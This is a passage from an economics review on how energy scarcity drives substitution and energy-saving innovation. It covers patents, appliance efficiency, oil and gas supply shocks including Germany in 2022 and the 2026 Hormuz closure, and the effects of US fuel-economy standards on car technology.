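When σ is close to zero, so is the exponent 1/ρ, and B is approximately Y/E. At an elasticity of 0.02, doubling energy's share changes B by only 1.4%. The technology series is therefore almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy, the inverse of energy intensity, and has all the problems of that ratio.

One of these is the composition effect, in which B rises when a steel mill closes and a software company opens. Hassler and colleagues do not separate out this effect. Because they count only fossil fuel, a switch to nuclear power also looks like better technology, but this matters less. Fossil fuels fell from 91% of American energy use in 1949 to about 85% in 2008, which could raise B by about 7%, out of a total rise of roughly 140%.

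Gradual substitution is a more serious problem. The method assumes a single elasticity of substitution, estimated from yearly changes, so it counts any slower adjustment as technical progress. But a factory owner who replaces an old boiler with an efficient model already on sale in 1970 has only moved along the production function. Hassler and colleagues compare their model to putty-clay capital.

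The timing of technical progress depends on this distinction. Suppose that firms can replace energy over several years with an elasticity of 0.25, and that energy's share of income doubled between 1973 and 1981 and halved again by 1998. The same formula then gives growth in B of about 0.9% a year in 1973–81 and about 3% a year in 1982–98. Technology would have improved faster while energy was getting cheaper, the opposite of what Hassler and colleagues conclude. They can fairly reply that an elasticity this high produces implausible jumps in yearly data, but it would not do so if firms replaced equipment slowly.

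Starting the comparison in 1949 also makes the break in 1973 look larger. Shanker and Stern (2018) report that American energy use per unit of output fell by 1.2% a year between 1900 and 1950. Growth of 2.44% a year after 1973 is about twice that rate, but sixteen times the 1949–73 rate. An economy that saves energy at the 1900–50 rate would recover from a 10% cut in about nine years.

Rules for buildings, appliances and factories may also have raised B, as may public spending on energy research, and Hassler and colleagues control for neither. Fuel-economy rules for private cars explain little here because the series excludes those cars' fuel. The 1978 law that pushed power stations towards coal also explains little, because it only replaced one fossil fuel with another.

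### Energy patents

Patents are a more direct record of invention, since each describes a particular idea and has a date. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether high energy prices led to more energy inventions. He measured each field's share of all successful domestic patent applications, which would not change if a new law made everyone file 5% more patents.

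Popp's model also accounts for existing knowledge, because inventors build on earlier work, and measures how useful that knowledge was by how often later patents cited it. The main result, as reported in a survey of the field by Popp, Newell and Jaffe (2010), is that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect arriving within five years. At that elasticity, doubling energy prices would raise patenting by about 28%.

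Popp (1999), an earlier version of the study, covers 22 groups of technologies, such as solar energy and the reuse of industrial waste heat. In most of them, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that inventors had used up the best ideas. Consistent with this, later patents in most fields attracted fewer citations, even after adjusting for their age. In that version, yearly changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge affected patenting about twice as much as changes in price did.

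The price effect depends heavily on this citation measure. When Popp replaced it with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy invention. Popp takes this as evidence that the trend is a poor substitute, because the usefulness of knowledge in some fields, such as fuel cells, rose for a while before it fell. That interpretation is reasonable, but the price effect is less secure than its statistical significance suggests, because changing one control variable reverses its sign.

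Public research is another possible explanation, since federal support for energy research peaked under President Carter and fell sharply a year after President Reagan took office in 1981. Popp still found a price effect after controlling for this spending. Because prices also influence budgets, Popp estimated the effect of spending using only the part that the president's party and the previous year's budget could predict.

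Some of the patents may not represent new ideas. Patents for new sources of energy responded to prices almost immediately, and Popp suggests that inventors took some of these ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. In *Lessons From Patents* (2003), Popp adds that most patents have little commercial value and that companies keep many inventions secret. Patent counts are therefore a better guide to where inventors directed their effort than to how much energy people saved.

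### Air conditioners in the Sears catalogue

With product data, researchers can distinguish new technology from a different choice among existing designs. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999) uses the prices and specifications of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, mostly from Sears catalogues. The data for room air conditioners cover 1958 to 1993, and the data for the other products cover shorter periods.

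For each product, they estimated a curve showing how much more it cost to make a model that used less energy but had the same capacity. Technology improves overall when the whole curve shifts so that manufacturers can make models that are both cheaper and more efficient. It improves in an energy-saving direction when the curve becomes flatter, so that extra efficiency costs less. Manufacturers can also offer more efficient models from the existing curve, without new technology.

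Energy prices had no clear effect on the overall pace of improvement, but they did affect its direction for air conditioners. A 10% rise in the price of electricity reduced the extra cost of efficiency by about 10% three years later. Newell and colleagues found no such effect for water heaters. In 1975, cutting energy use by 10% added about 40% to the cost of a water heater, compared with 4% for a room air conditioner and 12% for a central one.

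They then simulated what manufacturers would have offered if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. By 1993, electricity had actually become 24% more expensive relative to manufacturing inputs, and gas 69%. The table shows the rise in the average efficiency of models on sale, as a percentage of the 1973 level.

| Product | Total rise, 1973–93 | Due to energy prices | Due to efficiency standards | Due to neither |
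|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 29.7 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 12.7 |
| Central air conditioners (to 1988) | 58.9 | 16.1 | No standards yet | 36.8 |
| Gas water heaters | 11.2 | 5.1 | 7.6 | −1.1 |

The parts do not add up exactly because the effects interact. Energy prices account for 27% to 46% of the improvement, although the estimate for room air conditioners has a standard error of 5.0 and could be zero. The 2010 survey by Popp and colleagues reports that efficiency would have been a quarter to a half lower without the price rises. But the original finding is that a quarter to a half of the improvement would not have happened, which would have made the average model only 5% to 16% less efficient.

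Even these shares overstate how much technology the price rises produced, because they count manufacturers offering models they already knew how to make. The estimated effect of standards has a similar flaw. Congress set minimum efficiency levels in 1987, and average efficiency rose mainly because the least efficient models disappeared from sale. Newell and colleagues averaged the models on offer without weighting them by sales, so their averages do not measure what households bought.

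Price and regulation also worked together. The range of room air conditioners and water heaters on sale responded clearly to energy prices only after the government required labels showing energy use. The range of central air conditioners responded without labels, perhaps because buyers consider running costs more carefully when making a large purchase. Newell and colleagues note that government research may have caused some of the improvement that neither prices nor standards explain.

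### Substitution within a year and over decades

American producers could hardly replace energy with other inputs within a year, yet energy's share of income showed no clear trend between 1949 and 2009. An elasticity of 1 would produce a stable long-run share. Hassler and colleagues explain both facts by assuming that existing technology fixes how much energy producers need today, while research can change that amount later. When energy becomes scarce, its share of costs rises, which makes energy-saving research more profitable until the share stabilizes. In the 2019 version of their model, fossil fuel would eventually take 100% of income if research could not respond. Casey designed the putty-clay model to match both the low short-run substitution and the stable long-run share.

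An elasticity of 0.0044 may be too low even for a single year. It implies that a 10% rise in the price of energy reduces its use by 0.04%, compared with 2.4% in the earlier survey of about 2,000 estimates. Part of the gap comes from leaving out car fuel, which drivers cut back on fairly quickly when petrol gets expensive. The rest may come from the assumption of smooth technical change, which pushes the estimate towards zero.

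Researchers disagree about how much of the long-run response comes from invention. Popp (1998) simulated a 10% energy tax in 13 energy-intensive industries. Substitution saved more energy at first, but new inventions saved much more in the long run because knowledge accumulates. Wurlod and Noailly (2016) studied 14 industrial sectors in 17 OECD countries from 1975 to 2005 and found a much smaller effect. In the median sector, 1% more patenting of environmental technology was associated with 0.03% lower energy intensity.

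Together with Popp's later estimate for patents, that figure implies that doubling energy prices lowers energy intensity through patented inventions by less than 1%. The calculation is rough because the two studies count different patents. But B rose by about a third between 1973 and 1981, so patented inventions probably explain little of that rise. More of it must have come from existing equipment, changes in what Americans produced, and unpatented improvements.

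## How much output is lost when energy is suddenly cut off?

American GDP shrank by 2.5% after the first oil shock in the 1970s, but later shocks did less damage, and German GDP barely fell when the country lost its main gas supplier in 2022. Hassler and colleagues estimated that producers in the United States can hardly replace energy within a year, which implies that a sudden shortage should greatly reduce output. The 1970s seemed to confirm this, but the later losses were smaller than it would suggest.

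### The same price rise before and after 1984

Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí (2007), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Oil Price Shocks*, estimated how the American economy responds to a 10% rise in the price of oil. They fitted the same equations, which link the oil price to consumer prices, wages, GDP and employment, separately to the years before 1984 and the years from 1984 to 2005. In the earlier period, GDP fell and consumer prices rose noticeably over the two or three years after the oil price increase. In the later period, both effects were much weaker, and the loss of GDP was less than half as large.

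Blanchard and Galí considered four explanations for why oil shocks did less damage in the 2000s than in the 1970s, and concluded that all of them mattered. The economy used less oil per dollar of GDP. Wages had become more flexible, so firms had less need to cut jobs when oil prices rose. Central banks had convinced people that they would keep inflation low, so higher oil prices no longer set off a round of wage and price rises. Luck also played a part, because the oil shocks of the 1970s had coincided with other shocks, such as jumps in the prices of other raw materials.

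GDP may respond less to an oil shock because the economy uses less oil, or because of flexible wages, trusted central banks or good luck. Only the smaller use of oil concerns the link between oil and output, since the other three would soften almost any shock. A weaker response of GDP is therefore poor evidence that producers found it easier to replace oil.

Cutting off a fuel reduces output much more when the fuel makes up a larger share of spending, even if it is equally hard to substitute. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) calculates that, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, a 20% cut in a fuel lowers output by 2.7% if the fuel makes up 1% of spending and by about 4.5% if it makes up 2%. The paper uses this to explain why the gas shock of 2022 hurt less than the oil shocks. Spending on oil rose from about 1.5% of world GDP to 7% in the 1970s, while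 spending on gas rose from about 1% to 3.5% in 2022.

They also think households react more strongly to petrol prices, which follow the market closely, than to heating bills, which depend on longer contracts. After five earlier oil shocks, Americans bought fewer cars, and the lost sales accounted for much of the fall in GDP. A production function leaves out such losses, which occur when factories have enough fuel but too few customers.

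### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Germany got 27% of its primary energy from natural gas and bought more than half of that gas from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued over whether they could manage without Russian gas. The head of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast output losses of 6% to 12%, and the head of an industry-funded think tank warned that unemployment could rise by 2.5 to 3 million.

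Bachmann and colleagues, in the study that put energy's share at 4%, forecast that output would be 1% to 3% lower in the first year of a cutoff than if gas supplies continued. They called this loss "substantial but manageable". Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that using mathematical models this way was irresponsible, and Germany kept buying the gas.

The two sides disagreed mainly about substitution, because without any, a 20% cut in gas would cut output by 20%. Bachmann and colleagues modelled 30 industries in 40 countries to allow for shortages spreading from one industry to the next. The largest loss in the model was 2.3% of national expenditure. They rounded this up to 3% because the model left out the further fall in output and jobs caused by lower consumer spending.

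Russia then cut off the gas itself, reducing flows through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40% in June 2022, later to about 20%, and to nothing on 31 August. The table compares German gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of 2019–21, and lists the savings that Bachmann and colleagues had expected in August 2022.

| User | Usual use, TWh | Use in 2022/23, TWh | Actual saving | Expected saving |
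|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | 17% | 16% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | 2% | 45% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | 20% | 25% |

Germany used a fifth less gas. Its GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stayed roughly flat for three quarters. Industry used about 26% less gas, but total industrial production declined only slightly. If industry had needed a fixed amount of gas for each unit of output, production would have fallen by about 26% too. Dutch industry used almost 30% less gas and produced more than the year before.

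German government aid still left households a reason to save energy. If the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours would see its bill rise from €500 to €2,500. The German scheme would credit it with 80% of its past use multiplied by the gap between 25 and 12 cents, or €1,040. The credit would not shrink if the household used less, so each kilowatt-hour saved would still cut its bill by 25 cents. Under a 12-cent price cap, each would cut the bill by only 12 cents.

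### Why a country adapts more easily than a factory

Managers were often right that their plants could not run without gas, but it did not follow that the whole country couldn't. Suppose every factory needs gas in fixed proportion to its output, and ammonia plants burn 20% of the gas but produce 1% of the country's output. If the gas supply falls by 20% and those plants close, the country loses 1% of its output, provided their customers can buy ammonia elsewhere. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy can have an elasticity of substitution of 1 even if none of its factories can substitute between inputs.

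BASF cut ammonia production at its German site in Ludwigshafen and made more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was much cheaper. According to a study that Moll and colleagues cite, about 300 products account for 90% of German industry's gas use, and most of them are widely traded.

Plants that could not adapt lost output. Production in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, paper and metals, fell by close to 20%. These industries made up only 16.4% of industrial production, so a 20% fall there lowers the total by 3.3%. Manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of the German economy, so this lowers GDP by roughly 0.8%. Output in the other industries hardly changed. Moll and colleagues found no sign of the knock-on effects that much of the debate in spring 2022 had been about, in which a lack of gas would stop the production of glass, then bottles, then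 medicine.

Having time to adapt also reduces the loss. A glassmaker cannot switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but at least one German firm made the switch given some months.

However, part of Germany's gas saving came from a shift away from making gas-intensive goods at home, as when BASF moved ammonia production abroad. Moll and colleagues did not yet have data on gas use by industry when they wrote, so they could not separate factories that made the same goods with less gas from factories that made less. Their data are strong evidence that Germany could do without the gas, but much weaker evidence that its factories learned to make the same goods with less of it.

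### Lower wages, dearer imports and a mild winter

GDP measures what a country produces, and Germans could produce as much as before and still become poorer. Spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4% at the peak, and nearly all of it went abroad. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn criticised Bachmann and colleagues for ignoring this loss. Their estimates did include it, because they measured losses in national expenditure, but the later argument that GDP held up leaves it out. The Federal Statistical Office found that real wages fell by about 4% in 2022, the largest fall since its series began in 2008. More expensive gas was only one cause, but workers could reasonably disagree with economists about whether the losses were "manageable".

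Germany also never had to absorb the full loss of Russian gas, because it replaced most of it. The lost supply equalled 41% of normal consumption. Extra imports from Norway, the United States and other countries made up about 33 percentage points of that, though some of this gas went into storage. Without those imports, Germany would have had to cut its consumption by twice as much as it did.

Under Moll and colleagues' formula, with their 1% share for gas, a 41% cut in gas at an elasticity of 0.05 lowers output by about 25%, compared with 2.7% for a 20% cut. The elasticity was probably higher than 0.05, since at that value a 20% cut would have raised gas to about 41% of spending. The observed rise to 4% fits an elasticity of about 0.14, which gives a loss of 0.5% for the 20% cut and about 4% for the 41% cut. This estimate is rough because buyers across Europe, not just in Germany, set the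 gas price. Still, the forecast of moderate losses depended on finding other sellers as well as on using less gas.

Suppliers rerouted tankers of liquefied gas to Europe because Europeans paid extremely high prices, so part of the shortage moved to the buyers who would otherwise have received the gas. The rest of the European Union also used 18% less gas, which freed some for Germany.

The mild winter reduced heating, but gas use in the second half of 2022 was 23% below normal even after researchers adjusted for temperature. Germany was also unlucky in that French nuclear plants broke down and a drought cut hydropower, which is why its power stations saved almost no gas.

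Weather matters more for the claim that Germany could have stopped buying in April 2022. Moll and colleagues point out that Germany imported about 100 TWh of Russian gas between April and August and had about 160 TWh in storage when the winter ended. Without those imports, 60 TWh would have remained, about a quarter of storage capacity. But a winter cold enough to raise household use by a fifth would have used 56 TWh of that. An early embargo was therefore feasible in the winter Germany had, but it would have been risky in a cold one.

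Finally, the forecasts compared GDP with what it would have been without the cut-off, which nobody can observe. The 1.9% growth of 2022 is weak evidence, because most of that year came before the cut-off and Germany was still recovering from the pandemic. By the third quarter of 2023, GDP was about 0.4% below its level a year earlier. The loss was therefore between 1% and 3% if Germany would otherwise have grown by 0.6% to 2.6%. That range is plausible but wide, and rising interest rates may explain some of the weakness. A 12% loss would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by more than 11%, which is not credible, and even a 6% loss would require growth of more than 5%.

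### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Germany could buy gas from someone else, but the world as a whole cannot, so the closure of the Strait of Hormuz is a harder test. About a quarter of seaborne oil trade passed through this exit from the Persian Gulf until Iran blocked most traffic after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February 2026. On 19 November the IEA called the crisis the biggest energy supply shock on record (Jeles, 2026, *IEA calls Hormuz crisis biggest energy supply shock on record*).

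Published figures for the lost oil range from under 3 to over 11 million barrels a day, because they measure different things. The table's figures come from the IEA's July report and from two accounts of its November report, Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) and 崔's *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (2026).

| What the figure measures | Compared with | Change, million barrels a day |
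|---|---|---|
| Gulf oil production, June | Before the war | −11.4 |
| World oil production, June | Before the war | −9.4 |
| Gulf oil exports by all routes, June | Before the war | −7.9 |
| World oil production, March–September average | Same months of 2025 | −8 |
| World oil production, October | October 2025 | −2.9 |
| World oil production, all of 2026 (forecast) | 2025 | −4.8 |
| World oil demand, all of 2026 (forecast) | 2025 | −2.7 |

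In June, Gulf exports had fallen by less than Gulf production because producers were emptying full tanks and ships. World production had also fallen by less than Gulf production, which implies that producers elsewhere were pumping about 2 million barrels a day more. The fall in demand is the closest of these measures to the effect on the economy, because it approximates the oil people had to do without.

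Only a little over half of the production lost from March to September reached consumers as a shortage. Consumption was down by about 4.4 million barrels a day over most of that period, and withdrawals from stocks covered another 2.4 million or so of the loss. The remaining 1.2 million or so is close to the surplus that the world had been putting into storage in 2025.

The IMF's October outlook estimated that the closure would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nothing had offset it. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), four things reduced the net loss to about 0.3 points: Gulf producers rerouted oil, other countries produced more, owners drew down stocks, and the world economy used less oil per dollar of output than it once did. Xinhua does not report how much each contributed, so the whole 0.6-point reduction cannot be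 attributed to lower oil intensity.

The drop in the IMF's growth forecast matches the net loss, but partly by coincidence. Before the war, the IMF had planned to forecast growth of 3.4% for 2026, its chief economist told AFP in an interview carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Its October forecast was 3.1%, the same as in April, when it assumed a short conflict. By October it expected the strait to stay closed until March 2027, but a boom in AI investment was making up for the additional damage.

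The loss is also larger than a simple production function suggests. If world GDP is about $120 trillion, the IMF's oil prices imply that the world's oil bill rose from about 2.2% of GDP in 2025 to about 3% in 2026. The approximation that Bachmann and colleagues used puts the loss from a 4.5% fall in oil production at about 0.1% of world output. The rest of the IMF's 0.3-point loss presumably comes from things the formula leaves out, such as lost gas exports, war damage and weaker consumer spending.

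Losses are much larger than the average in the countries that depend on the strait. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026 and those of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by more than 10%. Oil exporters that cannot ship their oil cannot replace those exports within the year.

### Stocks that run out and savings that last

The offsets differ in how long they can last. Owners can use a stored barrel only once, and they usually want to replace it later. By the end of October, the world's observed oil stocks had fallen by 462 million barrels since the war began. The IMF warned that stocks were nearing levels at which prices could jump sharply.

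Emergency reserves are shrinking too. In October the IEA's members agreed to speed up the release of about 100 million barrels (Schuler, 2026, *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*). A month later they still had to supply 71 million barrels of their pledged release by the end of February (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*). That is about 0.7 million barrels a day, or a quarter of the fall in demand expected from October to December.

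Government support is another temporary buffer, since it moves the cost from households and firms to taxpayers. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports that the IMF lists this support among the reasons for the economy's resilience and warns that such buffers have limits.

New routes can last longer, but some are dangerous. Gulf exporters have recovered sales partly through "dark crossings", in which tankers switch off their tracking signals to avoid attack. Extra production elsewhere depends on spare capacity. In June the exporters' group OPEC+ had only 0.17 million barrels a day of usable spare capacity, and almost all of its other spare capacity belonged to Gulf producers.

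Lower oil intensity is the most durable of the four offsets, but most of the decline happened in the decades between 1973 and the war. It is therefore weak evidence of how well people adapted in 2026. To judge that, we would need to know how much of this year's fall in oil use will persist.

World oil demand will fall by about 2.6% in 2026 if the IEA's November forecast holds, while GDP grows by 3.1%. Oil use per dollar of GDP would then drop by about 5.5%, more than twice the fall in 2025. Some of this drop comes from lost supply, as the war disrupted Gulf exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas and consumption fell with them. Other savings could last. The IEA says electric vehicles and more efficient engines are slowing the recovery in demand for road fuel.

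The IEA expects demand to rise by 2 million barrels a day in 2027, which would recover about three quarters of the loss. Demand would still be 0.7 million barrels a day below its 2025 level after two years of economic growth. This shortfall cannot yet count as a lasting change, because the IMF assumes that oil will still cost $87 a barrel in 2027 and that conditions will not return to normal until October of that year.

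Supply has recovered faster than demand since the IMF published its estimate. World production reached 105.4 million barrels a day in October and exceeded demand for the first time since the war began. The IEA now expects a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter, having previously forecast a deficit. In July it forecast that demand in the last quarter would be 1.2 million barrels a day higher than a year earlier, but in November it forecast that demand would be 2.7 million lower.

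The surplus is mostly crude oil at sea. Stocks on land were still falling in October, diesel remained scarce, and Brent crude, the main international benchmark, cost about $96 a barrel in mid-November.

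## What did fuel-economy standards change about cars?

The oil shocks also led the US Congress to create the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975. These set a minimum average, in miles per gallon (mpg), for the new vehicles each manufacturer sells in a year. The target is lower for light trucks, a class that includes pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles (SUVs), than for passenger cars. The car standard rose from 18 mpg in 1978 to 27.5 mpg in 1985, while the truck standard was still 22.5 mpg in 2008, according to *CAFE Regulation, New Vehicle Characteristics and Social Welfare* (Klier and Linn, 2008).

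CAFE limits petrol per mile, an input intensity, but not total petrol use, which also depends on how many vehicles people own and how far they drive them. Americans drove about two and a half times as many miles in 2024 as in 1975. Manufacturers could also miss the target and pay a fine. General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017, according to Claims Journal (2025).

The average is based on fuel used per mile, so inefficient vehicles weigh heavily in it. A firm that sells one 20 mpg car and one 40 mpg car averages 26.7 mpg, because the two cars together use 7.5 gallons to drive 100 miles each.

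The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected data on every new model since 1975. Its latest report, EPA (2026), estimates that the average real-world fuel economy of new vehicles rose from 13.1 mpg in 1975 to 22.0 in 1987, fell to 19.3 by 2004, and then rose to a record 27.2 in 2024. The preliminary figure for 2025 is 28.1. Some of the recent gain came from battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, whose electricity use EPA converts into its petrol equivalent. Without them, the 2024 average was 25.6.

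### Where the petrol goes

A car's engine has to overcome the resistance of the tyres and the drag of the air, and it has to supply extra force whenever the car speeds up. On a flat road the total force is:

F = c · m · g + ½ · ρ · C · A · v² + m · a

Here m is the car's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, c the tyres' rolling resistance, ρ the density of air, C the drag coefficient (a measure of how smoothly the car's shape passes through the air), A its frontal area, v its speed and a its acceleration. Force times distance gives the energy needed, and dividing that by the engine's efficiency gives the fuel energy used.

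At a steady 60 miles per hour, a 1,500 kg car with typical tyres and a typical shape faces about 150 newtons of resistance from its tyres and 280 from air drag. If the engine turns a quarter of the fuel's energy into motion, the car gets about 48 mpg. At 75 miles per hour, drag rises to about 440 newtons and fuel economy falls to about 35 mpg. In town, drag is small and braking wastes more energy. Each stop from 30 miles per hour turns as much energy into heat as the car needs to cruise another 600 metres at that speed. That loss is proportional to mass, so weight matters most in traffic.

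Power affects fuel use less directly. The car above needs only about 15 horsepower to hold 60 miles per hour, while the average new American vehicle in 2024 had 258. An engine running so far below its capacity uses much of its fuel to overcome its own friction and to pull air past a nearly closed throttle. A larger engine therefore burns more fuel even if the driver never uses its full power.

Regulation and oil prices can't change this equation, but engineers can change several of its terms by designing smoother bodies, better tyres and engines that waste less. At any date, the best designs define a frontier, which is the highest fuel economy a manufacturer can reach for each combination of weight and power at a given cost. A manufacturer can move along the frontier by building lighter, slower cars. New technology can shift the frontier so that a car of the same weight and power goes further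 on a gallon.

### Knittel's estimate of the frontier

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated how far the frontier shifted using nearly every car and light truck model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. The main equation is:

ln(mpg) = T + β₁ · ln(weight) + β₂ · ln(horsepower) + β₃ · ln(torque) + other features

Torque is the engine's turning force, and the other features include diesel engines, manual gearboxes and the manufacturer. T has a separate value for each year and measures how much more fuel-efficient a vehicle is than one of the same weight and power from 1980. It therefore represents shifts of the frontier, while the β terms describe the frontier's slope.

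A car that weighs 10% less gets about 4.2% more miles per gallon, and one with 10% less horsepower gets about 2.6% more. For light trucks, torque affects fuel economy more than horsepower does.

By 2006, T had risen by about 0.5 for both cars and trucks. Knittel concludes that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% if vehicles had kept their 1980 weight and power, whereas it actually rose by 15%. Converting T from logarithms gives slightly more than 60% for most versions of the equation. EPA's current real-world series shows a rise of only about 5%, from 19.2 to 20.1 mpg, partly because EPA's older estimates are somewhat too high.

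The table applies the estimated coefficients to Knittel's averages for the cars on offer to show how the improvement was used. The effects multiply, so they do not add up to the total.

| What changed in cars on sale, 1980–2006 | Size of the change | Effect on miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (the year effect) | 0.511 in logs | +67% |
| Horsepower | 111 to 247 | −19% |
| Weight | 3,042 to 3,455 pounds | −5% |
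| Torque | 226 to 330 pound-feet | −2% |
| Fewer diesels, and manual gearboxes losing their advantage | – | −5% |
| Predicted total | – | +20% |
| Actual total | 22.9 to 27.1 mpg | +18% |

Only about a third of the improvement in car technology, measured in logarithms, went into fuel economy, and most of the rest went into horsepower. Because buyers were getting faster and heavier cars, someone who looked only at fuel per mile would have concluded that the technology had nearly stopped improving.

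The size of the shift is uncertain. Knittel's estimates of the gain for cars ranged from about 53% to 86% when he let the slope of the frontier change over time or matched each car with similar cars from 1980. His 2009 draft of *Automobiles on Steroids* estimated a gain of nearly 50% for cars and trucks.

It is also unclear how much of T is invention. Front-wheel drive, gearboxes with more speeds, and a device that stops automatic gearboxes from slipping all spread through the fleet in the early 1980s, but manufacturers had known how to make some of them long before. If manufacturers just spent more on each car's engine and gearbox, they were substituting equipment for fuel rather than inventing. Knittel tested this by adding each model's list price to the equation, and T for cars fell only from 0.511 to 0.500. This suggests that higher spending explains little of T, but the test is not conclusive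 because list prices also reflect upholstery, brand and profit margins.

### Regulation or petrol prices?

Technology improved fastest in the early 1980s, when the car standard was rising by about 6% a year and petrol was expensive. Knittel tried to separate the two effects by comparing each year's progress with the real price of petrol and the change in the standard. For cars, a doubling of the petrol price was associated with about 2 percentage points more progress a year, and a 10% rise in the standard with about 1 point more. Progress averaged 3.5% a year while the car standard was rising to 27.5 mpg, compared with about 1.9% over the whole period. By these estimates, the standard explains less than half of that difference.

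The test uses only 26 yearly observations, and petrol prices and standards were both unusual in the same few years. The effect of the standard on cars is only marginally significant. A tighter truck standard appears to slow progress in trucks, but the estimate is too imprecise to mean much. Congress had announced the targets in advance, so manufacturers could start work years before a target rose.

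Klier and Linn stress the other response, movement along the frontier, in which manufacturers trade weight and power for fuel economy. They point out that manufacturers can change prices within a year, weight and power when they redesign a model every four or five years, and engines roughly every ten years. They find that cuts in weight and power explain most of the gain in fuel economy in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Technology then improved gradually, and manufacturers used the improvements to restore weight and power while fuel economy stayed constant.

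Applying Knittel's car coefficients to EPA's averages for all new vehicles gives a rough check on both accounts. The last column shows how fast the frontier must have shifted to produce the observed combination of fuel economy, weight and power.

| Model years | Fuel economy, mpg | Weight | Horsepower | Implied progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–81 | 13.1 to 20.5 | −21% | −26% | 4.5% |
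| 1981–2004 | 20.5 to 19.3 | +28% | +106% | 1.0% |
| 2004–24 | 19.3 to 27.2 | +6% | +23% | 2.1% |

In the first period, lower weight and power account for about 40% of the gain in fuel economy, whereas Klier and Linn attribute most of the gain to these reductions. Their analysis covers only cars from the three big American firms and measures power by engine size, so the results need not match exactly. They also cite earlier work by Greene, who attributed about half of the gain to technology. Both the reductions in weight and power and the improvements in technology were clearly large.

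The slow progress from 1981 to 2004 coincided with cheap petrol and flat standards. Petrol prices rose after 2004, and standards rose from 2011. About four fifths of the progress since then has gone into fuel economy, compared with none in 1981–2004. Excluding plug-in vehicles lowers recent progress to about 1.7% a year but hardly changes that share.

EPA reports that horsepower per cubic inch of engine has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 0.02 a year for fifty years, with little change between these periods. This suggests that prices and regulation had little effect on how fast basic engine design improved, and mainly affected how manufacturers used the improvement. Klier and Linn's *The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption* (2016) found that tighter American and European standards also affected the pace of adoption, making manufacturers adopt fuel-saving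 technology faster and offer less horsepower and torque than they otherwise would have.

Knittel's frontier also fit later data, keeping its shape and pace under new regulation while the trend in fuel economy changed. Using data up to 2006, Knittel projected that fuel economy would rise by 29% by 2020 if progress continued at its average rate while weight, power and the mix of cars and trucks stayed the same. On EPA's figures, it rose by 26%, while horsepower grew by about a sixth. Extending the 1981–2004 trend would have predicted no rise.

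### How station wagons became trucks

In 1975, more than 80% of new vehicles were sedans and station wagons. By 2024 their share had fallen below 25%, and 66% of new vehicles counted as light trucks. Many of these are used as family cars. A two-wheel-drive SUV that weighs less than 6,000 pounds fully loaded usually counts as a car, but the four-wheel-drive version of the same model can count as a truck and face a lower fuel-economy target. EPA reports that 77% of lighter SUVs met the truck definition in 2024, the highest share since at least 2000.

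Buyers moved towards types of vehicle that use more fuel, which lowered the average fuel economy of the fleet even as each type improved. If manufacturers had sold the 1980 mix of vehicle types in 2005, each with its actual 2005 fuel economy, the average would have been 21.9 mpg instead of 19.9. In 2024 it would have been 30.7 instead of 27.2. This composition effect works in the opposite direction from the usual one.

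The shift to trucks also weakened the regulation without any change in the law. Knittel notes that the average standard, weighted by sales, hardly changed after 1983 because truck sales grew. It is harder to say how much of the shift CAFE caused. Buyers also liked SUVs, and petrol was cheap for much of the period, but the lower target for trucks gave manufacturers a reason to encourage the shift.

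Since 2011, both car and truck targets have depended on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its four wheels, with lower targets for larger footprints. This stops manufacturers from meeting the standard just by selling smaller cars, but they may benefit from making each model bigger. Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design Incentives to Increase Vehicle Size*, simulated the market and found that average size would grow by 2% to 32% in most scenarios. In EPA's data, average size grew by 5.4% between 2008 and 2024, near the bottom of that range. Every vehicle type grew by at least 3%, and the rest of the increase came from buyers moving to larger types. We can't attribute the increase to the standard without knowing how much vehicles would have grown anyway.

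Japan provides much cleaner evidence, because its targets fell in steps as weight increased. Under the targets for 2010, a car of 1,260 kg had to travel 16 km on a litre, while one of 1,270 kg had to travel only 13. Knittel estimates that 10 kg of extra weight reduces fuel economy by about 0.3%, but here it lowered the target by 19%. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that cars clustered just above the weights at which the target dropped. Tastes and engineering would not produce clusters at exactly those weights. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response, by 110 kg on average, enough to make a typical car burn noticeably more fuel.

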